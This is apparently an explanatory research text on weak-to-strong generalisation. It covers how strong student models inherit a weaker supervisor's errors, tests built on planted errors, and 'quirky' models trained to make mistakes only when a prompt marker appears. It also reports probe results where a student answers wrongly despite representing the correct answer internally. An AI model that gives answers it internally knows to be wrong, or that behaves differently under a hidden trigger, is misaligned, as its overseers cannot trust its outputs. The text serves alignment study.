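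The evaluator can also vary how consistently the rule applies. If the student cannot tell which sequel reviews have reversed labels, it fits the labels best by answering all of those reviews correctly when 40% are reversed, and by answering them all wrongly when 60% are. A student that learns only that the errors occur in sequel reviews should therefore start copying them when about half of those labels are wrong. If copying starts well below half, the student has probably found some other pattern in the errors, and if it starts well above half, the student's existing knowledge of the task may be keeping it from copying sooner.

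#### Making planted errors more like human ones

Reversing labels by a simple rule produces errors unlike most human mistakes, which happen because people misunderstand something, run out of time or find a wrong answer convincing. Burns and colleagues point out that it is easy to choose errors, such as random noise, from which students generalise well, but that such errors model human supervision poorly.

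The difference could bias the results in either direction. A rule based on length is simpler than most human misconceptions, so a student may learn it more readily. But a reversed label on an easy item contradicts an answer the student already gives with high confidence. The student may be more likely to copy a human mistake on a difficult item, where its own confidence is also low. Planted hard labels also carry full confidence, while a real supervisor's confidence is often low on the items it gets wrong.

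Evaluators can improve the test by planting the result of a faulty method instead of a reversed answer. For example, the supervisor's label for 47 + 38 could be 75, the result of not carrying the 1. If the student also answers 75, it has very likely learned the faulty method, because other mistakes would usually give a different number. The evaluator can then measure s_W, the share of the supervisor's exact wrong answers that the student repeats, with little risk of chance matches.

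Another option is to limit the errors to marked contexts. The supervisor could be a "quirky" language model, which is trained to make mistakes only when the prompt contains a particular marker. The evaluator could ask the student the same question with and without the marker, keeping the difficulty constant. The student would also see correct answers to similar questions during training. If it still made the planted mistakes when the marker was present, it would have learned when its supervisor errs as well as how.

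### Correct answers inside a student that copies

A student that gives the supervisor's wrong answer may still represent the right one internally. Burns and colleagues tested for this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The table shows average accuracy on some of their text tasks.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on reference labels, original strong model | 72% |
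| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe trained on reference labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on reference labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations with a probe. The probe was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers after plain training on weak labels. The student must therefore have answered some items wrongly even though its activations contained enough information to answer them correctly.

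These averages cover all test items, but an evaluator could train the same kind of probe on separate reference-labelled items and score it only on the supervisor-wrong subset. If the student's own answers were right on 40% of that subset and the probe's on 70%, the student would be repeating many of the supervisor's errors despite having the information to avoid them. Changing how the student produces its answer might then help more than better training data. However, the probe is trained on reference labels, so part of its advantage may come from learning the task's conventions. Running the same probe on the original strong model would show how much of the 70% accuracy was possible before the student saw any weak labels.

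### Students that are good at predicting people

Burns and colleagues suggest that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating the supervisor will generalise less well. This matters because language models learn from human writing and may already be good at predicting human mistakes.

The theory of inherited error gives some support to this concern. Suppose a student model has an internal feature that accurately predicts a typical person's answers. If only its last layer is trained, the student could use that feature to fit human labels, including the mistakes. In Li and Cai's terms, the student can express nearly all of the supervisor's error, so it inherits nearly all of it. The misfit would be close to zero, and the guaranteed gain would therefore disappear. A more capable model could be more prone to this problem, because it has learned more about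 people as well as about the task.

Even if a model has a feature that predicts the person's labels, training may not use it. The model may also have a feature for the correct answer, and both features fit the labels wherever the person is right. The labels that the person gets wrong favour imitation, but if there are few of them and training is short, the student may rely mainly on whichever feature was stronger to begin with. Burns and colleagues saw students improve early in training, which is consistent with students finding the correct answer first.

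The existing experiments do not settle which effect is stronger. Larger students repeated fewer errors from small language models, but nothing in their pretraining had taught them to predict those models. Students copied the verdict almost completely when it was in the prompt, but no model can predict a person's judgement that accurately. Human supervision probably falls between these two cases.

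Burns and colleagues propose using people with limited knowledge, such as eight- or nine-year-old pupils, to supervise strong models. This would provide real human errors on questions with known answers. A planted-error experiment could test the effect of imitation skill more directly:

1. Make two copies of a strong model. Train one to predict the supervisor's answers on unrelated tasks, and give the other the same amount of training on the correct answers to those tasks.
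2. Fine-tune a ceiling model from each copy to check that they are still equally good at the main task.
3. Train both copies on the supervisor's labels for the main task.
4. Compare their a_W and a_R on the same test items.

If the copy that had practised predicting the supervisor had a lower a_W and a similar a_R, its skill at imitation would be the most likely cause. The supervisor would need to make the same kind of error across the tasks, such as taking sarcasm literally. Otherwise the practice would not help the student predict the supervisor's errors on the main task, and the two copies could perform alike for that reason alone.
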